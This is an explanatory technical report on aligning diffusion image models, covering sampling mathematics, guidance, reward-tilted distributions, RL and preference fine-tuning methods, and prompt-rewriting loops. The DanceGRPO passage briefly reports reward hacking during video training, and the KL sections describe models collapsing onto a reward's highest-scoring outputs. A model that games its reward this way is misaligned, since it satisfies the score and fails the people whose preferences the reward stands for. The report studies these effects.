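# Aligning diffusion image models at test time: implicit guidance and explicit reward-guided sampling

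## How a diffusion model makes an image and where it can be steered

A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. Stable Diffusion and many other text-to-image systems use this process to produce a picture from a typed prompt. Aligning such a model means bringing its pictures closer to what people meant and would prefer. Developers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its weights. They can also leave the weights alone and steer the network while it generates, which is called test-time or inference-time alignment. Steering always acts on some quantity that exists during generation.

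### Adding noise and taking it away

Training begins with real images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that many later models follow. They take an image x_0 from the dataset, with pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1, pick a random step t between 1 and T, and mix the image with Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t measures how much of the image is left at step t. (Papers usually write it ᾱ_t, but this report uses α for something else later.) It starts near 1, where x_t is almost the clean image, and falls to nearly 0 at t = T, where almost none of the image is left. The network receives x_t and t and outputs a guess at the noise, ε_θ(x_t, t). The training objective is just to reduce the squared difference between this guess and the true ε, averaged over images, steps and draws of noise.

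Because x_t is a known mixture, a guess at the noise is also a guess at the image. Put the predicted noise in place of the true noise, solve for x_0, and the result is the predicted clean image:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √a_t

Estimating the final image from a partly denoised one takes almost no extra compute, since the model predicts the noise anyway. Many steering methods rely on this estimate because it can be evaluated before the final image exists.

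Early in generation, though, x̂_0 is blurry because the model is trained to minimize squared error. When many different images could have produced the same noisy array, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a pixel is black (−1) or white (+1) equally often in the training data, and its noisy value is 0.5. Late in generation, with a_t = 0.96, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so the pixel is almost certainly white and the best prediction is 1.00. Early in generation, with a_t = 0.04, the noise is much stronger than the signal. White is then only slightly more likely than black, about 55 to 45, and the best prediction is 0.10, a mid-grey that the pixel never has in the training data. Similar averaging at other pixels blurs the whole image.

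Ho and colleagues tracked the predicted clean image, x̂_0, throughout sampling and found that large-scale features appear first and details last. They also generated several images from the same x_t, taken at various points. The images differed only in fine detail when x_t came from late in sampling, whereas they shared only broad features when it came from early on. This complicates steering, because the composition settles early, when the predicted clean image is hardest to judge.

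### From the starting noise to the finished image

Generation runs in the opposite direction, starting from x_T, an array of pure random noise. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise, and a sampler (the rule for taking the step) uses that prediction to compute a slightly cleaner x_{t−1}. The sequence from x_T to x_0 is called the trajectory. The sampler of Ho and colleagues takes 1,000 steps and adds a little fresh random noise at every step but the last, so the same x_T can produce different images.

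The fresh noise turns out to be optional. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, write a step as a sum of three parts:

x_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} · x̂_0 + √(1 − a_{t−1} − σ_t²) · ε_θ(x_t, t) + σ_t · z

The first term is the predicted clean image. The middle term puts back most of the noise that belongs at the next level, and the last term adds fresh noise z with strength σ_t. One choice of σ_t gives the sampler of Ho and colleagues. Setting σ_t to zero gives DDIM, a deterministic sampler in which the starting noise determines the final image. Both use the same trained network. DDIM can also skip most of the steps. In experiments by Song and colleagues, this made it 10 to 50 times faster, and runs of different lengths from the same x_T gave images with similar high-level features.

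The choice of sampler affects how an image can be steered because it determines where randomness enters. With a deterministic sampler, all the randomness is in the starting noise x_T, so finding a better image means finding better starting noise. A random sampler draws new noise at every step, so one can try several continuations of the same half-finished image and keep the promising ones. The network itself is deterministic in both cases. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* that fixing all the noise therefore fixes the image. They use the same framework for flow models, which are closely related and trained to reverse a similar noising process.

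### Latent space and the text encoder

Running all this on every pixel of a large image takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and restore it. The encoder shrinks each side by a factor f, so with f = 8 an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions. Diffusion happens in this compressed "latent" space, and a single pass through the decoder turns the final result into pixels. Here x_T, x_t and x̂_0 are all latent arrays. Anything that needs an image as input partway through, such as a model that scores images, normally requires a decoder pass first.

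The prompt enters through a text encoder, a network that turns the text into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. The denoising network reads them in its cross-attention layers. Each position in the image grid supplies a query vector, and each word supplies a key and a value. The layer compares the query with all the keys, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and passes the position a weighted sum of the values:

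Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the vectors. Lay the weights of one word out over the grid and they form an attention map, a rough picture of where in the image that word is acting. These maps exist at every denoising step, and a program can read or alter them.

### Classifier-free guidance and negative prompts

In practice most systems exaggerate the effect of the prompt, with a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replace the condition (a class label in their experiments, a prompt in text-to-image models) with an empty one some of the time. Dropping it in 10% or 20% of cases worked about equally well, and 50% worked worse. A single network thus learns to predict noise both with and without the condition. At each denoising step they run it twice and combine the outputs:

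ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(x_t, c) − w · ε_θ(x_t, ∅)

Here c is the prompt, ∅ the empty prompt, and w the guidance strength. *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) gives the equivalent form ε_θ(x_t, ∅) + s · (ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅)), where the scale s = 1 + w. A scale of s = 4 is therefore the same as a strength of w = 3.

As an example of guidance on a single pixel, suppose x_t = 0.6 at a step where a_t = 0.36, so that √a_t = 0.6 and √(1 − a_t) = 0.8. Suppose also that the network predicts noise of 0.45 with the prompt "a white cat" and 0.60 without it. The predicted clean values are then 0.4 and 0.2, so the prompt brightens the pixel by 0.2. With w = 2, the guided noise is 3 × 0.45 − 2 × 0.60 = 0.15, and x̂_0 rises to 0.8. With w = 4, the guided noise is −0.15 and x̂_0 is 1.2, which is brighter than white. Such overshoot is consistent with the saturated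 colours Ho and Salimans noticed in their strongly guided samples.

Ho and Salimans motivate classifier-free guidance with Bayes' rule. The ratio p(x_t | c) / p(x_t) is large for images that are much more typical of the prompt than of images in general, so it acts as a classifier that needs no separate training. With exact predictions, the difference between the two noise estimates would be proportional to the gradient of that ratio's logarithm. They warn that this is only an analogy for a real network, because the difference between two of its outputs need not be the gradient of any function.

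Guidance reduces variety. Ho and Salimans measured this on ImageNet images of 128 by 128 pixels, sampled in 256 steps, using FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images on which lower is better. FID was 7.27 without guidance, 2.43 at w = 0.3 and 21.53 at w = 4. Over the same range, the Inception Score, which rises when a classifier recognises the images with confidence, went from 82 to 421. A little guidance therefore improved both scores, while a lot produced very recognisable images that, as a set, matched the real ones less well than unguided images did. Steering with a reward model can cause much the same problem.

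A negative prompt is a small change to the formula. In place of the empty prompt goes a description of what the user does not want:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(x_t, p₊) − w · ε_θ(x_t, p₋)

If the negative prompt "a black cat" gives a predicted clean value of 0 in the example above, then w = 2 is enough to take the pixel to 1.2, because the two predictions lie further apart than before. The formula subtracts a prediction about the current noisy image; it does not delete a word. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, traced the attention maps of Stable Diffusion 2 over 30 steps. In their example, attention for the word "glasses" in a positive prompt settled on the woman's face within the first four steps. In a negative prompt, it did not reach the face until the eighth step. The two predictions are combined only in the subtraction, so the negative prompt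 has no face to attend to until the positive prompt has produced one.

Applying a negative prompt too early can add the object it was meant to remove. When Ban and colleagues used "glasses" as a negative prompt in only the first three steps, glasses appeared in an image that had none without the negative prompt. Their explanation is that adding or subtracting a faint glasses-like pattern on a plain background leaves a glasses-like pattern either way, and later steps sharpen it. To remove an object, they recommend introducing the negative prompt partway through, after the layout has formed.

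### CLIP as a measure of match

Asking people whether each picture fits its prompt is slow, so many experiments use CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. It has one network for images and one for text, and each outputs a single vector (512 numbers in the version that Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used). Training pushes up the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption and pushes it down for mismatched pairs. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Hessel and colleagues mostly saw values between about 0 and 0.4, so they stretch the scale:

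CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos, 0)

A cosine similarity of 0.3 becomes a score of 0.75. The score was designed to judge captions for a given image, but researchers working on image generation hold the text fixed and score the image.

There is decent evidence that CLIPScore tracks human judgement for plain descriptions. It correlated with one set of 17,000 expert ratings better than earlier metrics did, including those that compare a caption with human-written references. In a test that paired each true caption with a copy in which one noun was wrong, CLIPScore scored the true caption higher 87% of the time. The test never changes which object an adjective belongs to, so it is weak evidence that CLIP would detect when two animals have swapped colours.

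### Counting the cost

Papers measure the computation needed to generate an image by the number of function evaluations (NFE), which is how many times the denoising network runs. Thirty steps without guidance take 30 evaluations. Classifier-free guidance runs the network twice per step, so a 30-step image takes 60, and generating eight such images to keep the best takes 480. Ma and colleagues count the evaluations used to produce an image separately from those used to search for a better one. They search because extra denoising steps bring little improvement after the first few dozen.

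Which method scores better can depend on how compute is counted. With 256 steps, Ho and Salimans's method beat an older one that used a separate classifier, with an FID of 2.43 against 2.97, but it ran the large network twice per step. At 128 steps, which Ho and Salimans call the fair comparison for speed, its best FID was 3.02, slightly worse than the older method's.

NFE is also incomplete because it leaves out decoder passes, runs of any model that scores the images, and the time and memory needed to compute gradients. Ma and colleagues describe computing gradients back through the entire sampling process as typically prohibitive in both time and memory. Two methods with equal NFE can therefore take very different amounts of time.

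### What a misaligned image looks like

Given the prompt "a blue cat to the left of a red dog", a diffusion model may leave out the dog, draw a red cat and a blue dog, make both animals blue, or get the animals and colours right but put the dog on the left. *CoBind* (2026) calls these failures entity omission, attribute swap, attribute leakage and relation reversal, respectively. An image with any of them could still be sharp, well lit and pleasant to look at.

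*Attend-and-Excite* (2023) reported that the best models of the time could leave out subjects or give attributes to the wrong objects. Models have improved since then, but unevenly. In *WeGenBench*'s (2026) tests, the image generators GPT-Image-2 and Hunyuan kept colours and materials on the right objects even in crowded prompts, while GLM-Image and Z-Image-Turbo blended them, in one case making a concrete shoe orange. *DynEval* (2026) found that models still struggle with prompts that contradict ordinary experience, such as those with unusual size relationships, and suggests that they may fall back on what things normally look like.

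Training allows this partly because the objective averages squared error over every position in every image, and the colour of one animal's fur is a small part of that average. A network can probably get most of the reduction in error that a caption offers by treating "blue", "cat", "red" and "dog" as a loose set, without tracking which colour belongs to which animal. The captions are often uninformative as well. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) notes that earlier work links such failures to incomplete captions in web data. A caption like "our pets" on a photograph of a cat and a dog gives no information about which word goes with which animal, and photographs of blue cats are rare in any case.

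Better captions and larger networks help with all of that, but they do not close the gap between what is usual in the dataset and what people like best. A model that imitated the dataset perfectly would reproduce the images that usually accompany such captions, including their awkward crops and dull lighting. *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), starts from this mismatch between the training objective, which models the data, and human intentions and preferences.

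### Where one can intervene

The machinery described so far offers six places to act:

- the weights, by further training;
- the prompt, or the vectors the text encoder makes from it (its embedding), including the negative prompt;
- the attention maps inside the network;
- the starting noise x_T;
- the trajectory, by nudging x_t at some steps or by choosing between several continuations;
- the choice among finished images.

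Changing the model's weights is fine-tuning, and everything else on the list is test-time alignment. Liu and colleagues divide test-time alignment by whether an explicit preference objective enters during generation. Implicit guidance uses no such objective and adjusts the model's inputs or internal states, for example by rewording the prompt or strengthening the attention to a neglected word. Explicit reward-guided sampling uses an external reward r to direct generation. The reward typically comes from a reward model, a function that scores an image against its prompt and is usually trained on human choices. The simplest version, best-of-N, generates N images and keeps the one with the highest reward. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, argue that the more elaborate versions share one target, the model's own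 distribution tilted toward high reward.

Implicit and explicit guidance can intervene at the same point in image generation. For example, a program can choose the starting noise by examining the model's own attention maps, which is implicit guidance, or by following the gradient of a reward, which is explicit. Classifier-free guidance and negative prompts also count as implicit, though most users think of them as ordinary settings.

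Some methods are hard to classify as implicit or explicit guidance, and the survey does not sort them quite consistently. It files Promptist under implicit guidance, although Promptist learned to rewrite prompts by reinforcement learning on a reward built from CLIP similarity and an aesthetic score. It files ReNeg, which uses a reward to learn one negative embedding for all prompts, under explicit guidance. Both use the reward beforehand and don't need it to generate an image. A cleaner test is whether a reward directs the generation of each image, and by that test both are implicit.

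Sketches, masks and similar control inputs fall outside all three categories because they specify what to draw, not how to enforce a preference during sampling.

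## What fine-tuning and test-time alignment both aim at

Fine-tuning and test-time alignment act on different parts of the system, but in theory both aim to raise the reward r of the generated images while keeping them close to what the original model would have made. Without the second condition, a method could produce strange images that happen to score well.

### The reward-tilted distribution

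For a given prompt, write p(x) for the probability that the original model produces image x, and q(x) for the probability after alignment. The usual measure of how far q has moved from p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) · log(q(x) / p(x))

The sum runs over all images and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is the average, over the images the aligned model makes, of the log of how many times more likely each image has become. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q produces something that p never would. Dropping images raises the divergence much less. A model that stopped making half of its usual output, and kept the rest in proportion, would have a divergence of only log 2, or about 0.69. A KL penalty therefore discourages unrealistic images more strongly than it discourages a loss of variety.

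Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, start from a common way of combining the two aims. Choose the q that maximises

E_q[r(x)] − α · KL(q ‖ p)

where E_q is the average over images from q. The temperature α is the price of moving away from the original model. (Fine-tuning papers often write β for it.)

The best q has a simple form. Define

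q*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/α) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(x) · exp(r(x)/α) over all images, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = α · log(q*(x)/p(x)) + α · log Z. Substitute this for r in the objective, and p cancels:

E_q[r(x)] − α · KL(q ‖ p) = α · log Z − α · KL(q ‖ q*)

The first term on the right does not depend on q. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when q = q*, the reward-tilted distribution.

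Suppose a model makes three kinds of picture with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. At α = 1, the tilt multiplies each probability by e raised to the picture's score, which is 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. Dividing them by their sum, 1.75, gives new probabilities of about 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21.

| | Reward | Original model | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
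|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pictures | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Good pictures | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Striking pictures | 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Average reward | | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.38 |
| KL from the original | | 0 | 0.25 | 1.11 |

A model that made only striking pictures would get a reward of 2, but its divergence would be log 20, or 3.00. At α = 1 its objective would be −1.00, below the 0.35 from leaving the model unchanged. The tilted distribution scores higher than both, at 0.56.

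The tilt multiplies the odds between two images by exp(reward difference/α), so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving α, so values of α from papers with different reward models are not comparable. As α grows, q* approaches the original model, and as α approaches zero, q* concentrates on the highest-scoring images that the original model can produce.

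Generating images of a particular class is a special case. Uehara and colleagues take the reward to be log p(y | x), a classifier's log-probability that image x belongs to class y. At α = 1, the tilted distribution is p(x) · p(y | x) / Z, which by Bayes' rule is the original model's distribution over images of class y.

### The value of a half-finished image

The tilt is a statement about finished images, whereas a sampler has to act on noisy ones. It needs to know how promising a partly denoised image is. The soft value function measures this:

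v_t(x_t) = α · log E[exp(r(x_0)/α)]

The average covers all the ways the original model could finish x_t. If two endings with rewards 0 and 2 are equally likely, the soft value at α = 1 is log((1 + 7.39)/2) = 1.43, while the ordinary average is 1. The soft value is higher because the exponential gives more weight to the ending with the higher reward. This effect grows as α falls, and at α = 0.5 the soft value is 1.66.

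With this function in hand, the ideal denoising step is the original step, reweighted:

q*(x_{t−1} | x_t) = p(x_{t−1} | x_t) · exp(v_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/α) / exp(v_t(x_t)/α)

The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one, since exp(v_t(x_t)/α) is the average of the numerator's exponential over all possible next steps. When the step probabilities along a trajectory are multiplied together, each denominator after the first cancels the exponential in the previous step's numerator. The product is the trajectory's original probability times exp(r(x_0)/α), divided by the exponential for the starting noise. If the sampler also reweights the starting noise by exp(v_T(x_T)/α), the finished images follow q* exactly.

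That last correction hardly matters for a random sampler with many steps, because the final image depends little on the starting point. With a deterministic sampler, all of the alignment comes from this correction.

Suppose a half-finished image can continue in two ways, with equal probability. Continuation A ends with a reward of 0 or 2, equally often, and continuation B always ends with a reward of 1. Both have an average reward of 1, but at α = 1 their soft values are 1.43 for A and 1 for B. The ideal step therefore leads to A 61% of the time. From A, later steps reach the higher reward 88% of the time, so 53% of all finished images have a reward of 2. Tilting the distribution of finished images directly gives the same percentage.

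### Estimating the value

Nobody can compute the soft value exactly for a real image model, because there are too many ways to finish an image. There are three main methods for estimating it.

The way to estimate the value of x_t that takes the least compute is to score the predicted clean image, r(x̂_0), which adds only a decoder pass and one run of the reward model. Several well-known guidance methods do this, including universal guidance, which follows the gradient of an arbitrary reward or classifier.

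A sampler can also finish the image several times, score the results and average exp(r/α). This uses real endings, but each one requires running all the remaining denoising steps. The estimate also tends to be too low when there are few endings. In the example with rewards 0 and 2, the estimate averages 1.00 with one ending and 1.22 with two, while the true value is 1.43.

The third option is to train a second network to predict exp(r(x_0)/α) from the noisy image x_t. In what Uehara and colleagues call Monte Carlo regression, the developer generates many complete trajectories with the original model, scores the finished images, and trains the network on those scores. They also describe soft Q-learning, in which the network learns to match its own prediction for the next, slightly cleaner image, and repeated rounds of training carry information about the reward back to the noisier steps. Both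 methods do most of their computation before the first request, but the network is specific to one model and one reward, so changing either means training it again.

Small errors in the value can matter a lot when the tilt is strong. Madhow and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting distribution can be from q*. If r/α always lies between −B and B, the bound is proportional to e^(2B). For a reward between −1 and 1, halving α from 1 to 0.5 makes that factor about seven times larger. The bound describes the worst case, and real errors may be much smaller.

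Even with a perfect value function, a method must still sample from the reweighted step. Rejection sampling does this exactly by proposing ordinary steps and accepting each with a probability that rises with its value. Madhow and colleagues show that this may take up to e^(2B) proposals per step on average. For the same reward, this bound is about 7 at α = 1 but nearly 3,000 at α = 0.25. Practical methods approximate the reweighted step instead.

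### What goes wrong when one scores the predicted clean image

Replacing the soft value with r(x̂_0) makes two approximations. The first is to ignore the exponential weighting, which lowers the value from 1.43 to 1 in the example. The second is to replace the average reward of the possible endings with the reward of their average. These can be very different early in generation, when x̂_0 is a blur of all the endings.

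Suppose the two endings are a cat on the left of a sofa, with a reward of 0, and a cat on the right, with a reward of 2. Their average is a sofa with a faint cat on each side. A reward model trained on sharp pictures may well score this average below 0, lower than either image the sampler could produce. Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, therefore describe the early signal as unreliable. The error can also go the other way. If the reward favours images that compress into small files, the blurred average will probably score higher than either ending.

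Blur lowers the scores of undecided images more than those of decided ones. This matters because only differences between values affect the step, so an error that was the same for every candidate would do no harm. In the earlier example, the blurred prediction for continuation A might score 0.5, while B, whose endings all look alike, is predicted sharply and scores 1. The sampler would then choose A, the continuation that leads to the best images, only 38% of the time instead of the correct 61%.

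The error shrinks as x̂_0 sharpens, but by then the composition has largely settled.

### How fine-tuning pursues the same target

Fine-tuning changes the weights θ so that ordinary sampling produces high-reward images. It usually does not need an explicit value function. The main methods differ in how they use preferences about finished images to update the weights.

**Policy gradients.** Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DDPO, which treats denoising as a series of decisions. The situation at each point is the prompt, the step number and the noisy image x_t. The decision is the next image x_{t−1}, and the only reward comes at the end. This gets around a technical obstacle. The probability of a finished image is intractable, but each step of a random sampler draws from a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, so its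 probability is easy to compute. The gradient of the expected reward is then

E[ r(x_0, c) · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

where c is the prompt. Black and colleagues first subtract the average reward for the prompt and divide by its standard deviation. Training then makes all the steps of an above-average trajectory more likely and all the steps of a below-average one less likely. Since the formula uses only the score, r can be a black box. They trained Stable Diffusion on file size, on an aesthetic score, and on how well a vision-language model's description of the image matched the prompt.

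In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) independently developed much the same method and added a KL penalty. The divergence between the tuned and original models' finished images is again intractable, but they proved that it is at most the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, so they penalise that sum. The divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance σ² is the squared distance between their means, divided by 2σ². The penalty at each step therefore depends on how far the tuned model's average next image is from the original model's.

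Many reward models are neural networks, but methods that treat them as black boxes don't use their gradients. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol et al., 2023) introduces DRaFT, which backpropagates the reward's gradient through the decoder and all the denoising steps to update the weights. To save memory, DRaFT trains only LoRA weights, which are small matrices added to the frozen network, and recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them. It raised aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

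Clark and colleagues found that gradients explode as the sampling chain gets longer, and that differentiating through only the last of 50 steps gave the best reward for the compute. The resulting weights must still be applied in the early sampling steps to have their full effect.

AlignProp, from *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), also backpropagates rewards into the weights, and randomly varies how far back the gradient goes. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) compares this to training a recurrent network whose time steps are the denoising steps.

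**Preference pairs.** Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model and learns from pairs of images, of which people preferred one. It uses the tilted distribution in reverse. If an aligned model is the optimum for some reward, then that reward must be

r(x) = α · log(q*(x)/p(x)) + α · log Z

In the three-picture example at α = 1, striking pictures became 4.2 times as likely and plain ones 0.57 times as likely. The natural logarithms of these factors differ by 2, which equals the difference in reward.

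DPO combines this with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one image to another is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards. A difference of 2 means people would choose the striking picture 88% of the time. Log Z cancels in the difference in reward because it is the same for both images, so training can adjust the image model until its probability ratios fit the recorded choices.

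Diffusion models again have no tractable probability for a finished image. Diffusion-DPO gets around this with an upper bound on the loss, as *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains, and replaces log-probabilities with denoising errors. It adds noise to both images and compares how well the tuned model and a frozen copy of the original predict that noise. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the loss for one pair as

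−log σ(−β · T · ω · Δ)

where ω is a weight that depends on the noise level. Δ is the change in error on the preferred image minus the change in error on the rejected one. The loss falls when the tuned model improves more on the preferred image. It can also fall when the model gets worse at both, as long as it gets worse faster at the rejected one. The survey by Liu and colleagues notes that Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3 used Diffusion-DPO.

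**Group-based reinforcement learning.** Many newer image generators are flow models with deterministic samplers, which leave policy gradients nothing to work with, because no step has a useful probability. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, add random noise to each step and correct its direction, so that in theory the images at every noise level keep the same distribution as before. The model then generates a group of images for one prompt, and each image gets an advantage:

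A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training raises the probability of every step that produced an image with a positive advantage, lowers it for a negative one, and limits how far one update can go. If the model generates fresh images for every update, the limit has no effect. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) notes that the method then reduces to a policy gradient with a KL penalty, which is close to DPOK. One difference from DPOK is that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the reward for each prompt. When a group's scores are close together, the same penalty therefore allows a stronger tilt per unit of raw reward.

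Flow-GRPO used 10 denoising steps for its training images and the usual 40 afterwards. It raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions. The training reward used the same kind of automatic check as the test, on different prompts, so the gain shows that the method can optimise a well-defined reward, but not that people preferred the images. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes rapid growth in related research since mid-2025.

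*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to both diffusion and flow models, and to video as well as images. All images in a group share their starting noise, because different noise led to unstable training and reward hacking in video. Xue and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to increase HPS-v2.1, a score that approximates human preferences. The score rose from 0.239 to 0.365 with DanceGRPO, 0.297 with DDPO and 0.241 with DPO.

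### Which methods keep the KL term

Only some of these methods aim at the tilted distribution. DPOK and Flow-GRPO include a KL term in their objectives. Diffusion-DPO has no separate KL term, but its loss is derived from the KL-regularised objective and compares the fine-tuned model with the original throughout training. DDPO, DRaFT and AlignProp maximise the reward alone, and DanceGRPO leaves the KL term out by default.

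Without the KL term, α is in effect zero, and the optimum is a model that generates only its highest-scoring image. Clark and colleagues saw their models move toward this optimum, as the images improved at first and then became nearly identical. In practice, such methods depend on not reaching the optimum. Black and colleagues manually selected the last version of each model before its images deteriorated, and cited earlier work suggesting that a KL penalty may be no better than stopping early. Clark and colleagues tried both a KL penalty and early stopping, but had the most success with shrinking the LoRA weights after training, which moves the model part of the way back to the original.

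In the Flow-GRPO experiments, however, Liu and colleagues found that training with a suitable KL penalty took longer but reached the same high reward as training without one, and preserved image quality. When they trained on a human-preference score without the penalty, image quality held up but the variety of images collapsed. But Xue and colleagues report minimal differences in performance when they omit the penalty.

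These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a model can lose variety across a set of images while the average score per image keeps rising. Xue and colleagues' results also suggest that something has to restrain the reward. When they trained the flow model FLUX on HPS-v2.1 alone, its GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561, but with CLIP similarity as a second reward, it rose to 0.687. So a second reward can also work as a restraint, but there is a good case for a KL term when variety matters.

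### Paying once or paying for every image

Fine-tuning and test-time alignment differ in when they need extra computation and how far they commit a model to a particular reward. Fine-tuning needs the extra computation only once, during training. Xue and colleagues used 32 H800 GPUs to train flow-based image models, and a model trained this way takes no more compute to run than the original. But the training ties the weights to one reward, or one mixture of rewards. Xie and colleagues stress that developers have to repeat it for every new model, reward and version.

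Test-time alignment requires extra computation for every image. In one test by Black and colleagues, universal guidance took almost two minutes per image, compared with four seconds for ordinary sampling. But each request can have its own reward and α, so one user can ask for legible text and another for muted colours without any change to the weights. Some methods also work on models whose weights are private, if the owner gives access to the sampling process.

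Fine-tuning can also transfer what it learns between prompts. In Black and colleagues' experiments, the original model never produced "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have given no reward to learn from. Results for the prompt improved because the model was also training on easier ones. Test-time steering normally starts afresh with each request, and the tilt can only multiply probabilities that the original model already has. An image with almost no chance of appearing therefore needs a very large reward or extensive searching.

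A model fine-tuned with LoRA weights is less tied to one reward. Clark and colleagues could adjust the strength of the alignment after training by scaling these weights, and could blend two rewards by adding the weights trained for each. Neither change slowed generation, but each reward still needed its own training run first.

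## Steering without a reward model through prompts, attention and starting noise

Diffusion models often get a prompt wrong even though they can draw everything it describes. Given "a cat and a dog", Stable Diffusion may draw both animals, leave one out or blend the two, depending on the starting noise. Rewording the prompt, changing the network's attention or using better starting noise can fix many such failures without a reward model. Some of these methods need little computation, but others need as much as generating a hundred images or more. Liu and colleagues nonetheless describe such methods as generally lightweight.

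### Training a language model to rewrite prompts

Users of early Stable Diffusion versions got more attractive pictures by adding phrases like "highly detailed" and "digital painting" to their prompts. Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained a language model, Promptist, to do this automatically.

They started with 90,000 elaborate prompts from Lexica, a website where people share them. They made simpler versions of each prompt, for example by cutting the style words or having a larger language model rephrase it. "Dieselpunk blue wolf with fuzzy tail, concept art, dramatic, fantasy, pixiv" would lose its last five words. GPT-2, a small language model with 117 million parameters, learned to turn the simple versions back into the elaborate ones.

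In a second stage, Hao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to favour prompts that led to better pictures. Stable Diffusion drew three images for each rewritten prompt, and the reward was their average score on

(A_new − A_old) + min(20 · CLIP − 5.6, 0) − KL penalty

A is the output of an aesthetic predictor trained on human ratings, computed for images from both the new prompt and the user's original prompt. CLIP is the cosine similarity between the new images and the original prompt, which discourages the rewriter from changing the subject. The KL penalty keeps the rewriter close to the model produced by the first stage.

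In this formula, CLIP similarity above 0.28 adds nothing to the total. Below that, each drop of 0.01 subtracts 0.2 points, so a fall from 0.28 to 0.26 subtracts 0.4, which an aesthetic gain of 0.5 more than offsets. Promptist made roughly this trade on prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' requests, raising the aesthetic score from 5.47 to 6.26 while CLIP similarity fell from 0.28 to 0.26. Prompts elaborated by hand reached only 5.87, with the same fall in similarity. Three annotators also generally preferred the images from Promptist's prompts to those from the users' own.

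Hao and colleagues consider a similarity of 0.26 good enough, but *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Mañas, Astolfi and colleagues, 2024) used a more detailed check, breaking each prompt into simple questions and having a vision model answer them from the image. Promptist lowered this score by 3.6 percentage points on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model Hao and colleagues had developed it for. The style words it adds may be part of the reason. Promptist turned "A rabbit is wearing a space suit" into a request for digital art in the manner of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski, which would be worse for someone who wanted a photograph. Hao and colleagues report that their training prompts favour artwork over realistic photographs.

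The reinforcement learning took two and a half days on 32 GPUs. After that, each request needs only one extra run of a small language model, which takes very little compute compared with making the image.

### Revising the prompt in a loop

Mañas and colleagues' own method, OPT2I, has no training stage. It searches for a better wording separately for each prompt:

1. The image model draws four images from the user's prompt, and an automatic score measures how well they match it.
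2. A language model receives the prompt with its score and proposes five new wordings.
3. The image model draws four images from each new wording. The score still compares them with the user's original prompt.
4. The language model receives the five best wordings so far, with their scores, and proposes five more.

The loop ends after 30 rounds or when a reworded prompt gets a perfect score. Mañas and colleagues found a single CLIPScore too coarse, because it doesn't show which part of the prompt the image got wrong. They instead used a separate CLIPScore for each noun phrase, or the question-based Davidsonian Scene Graph score (DSG). For "a bike lying on the ground, covered in snow", the DSG questions are whether there is a bike, whether it is lying on the ground and whether snow covers it. The language model receives the answers and often moves a missing object to the front of the prompt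 or describes it in more detail.

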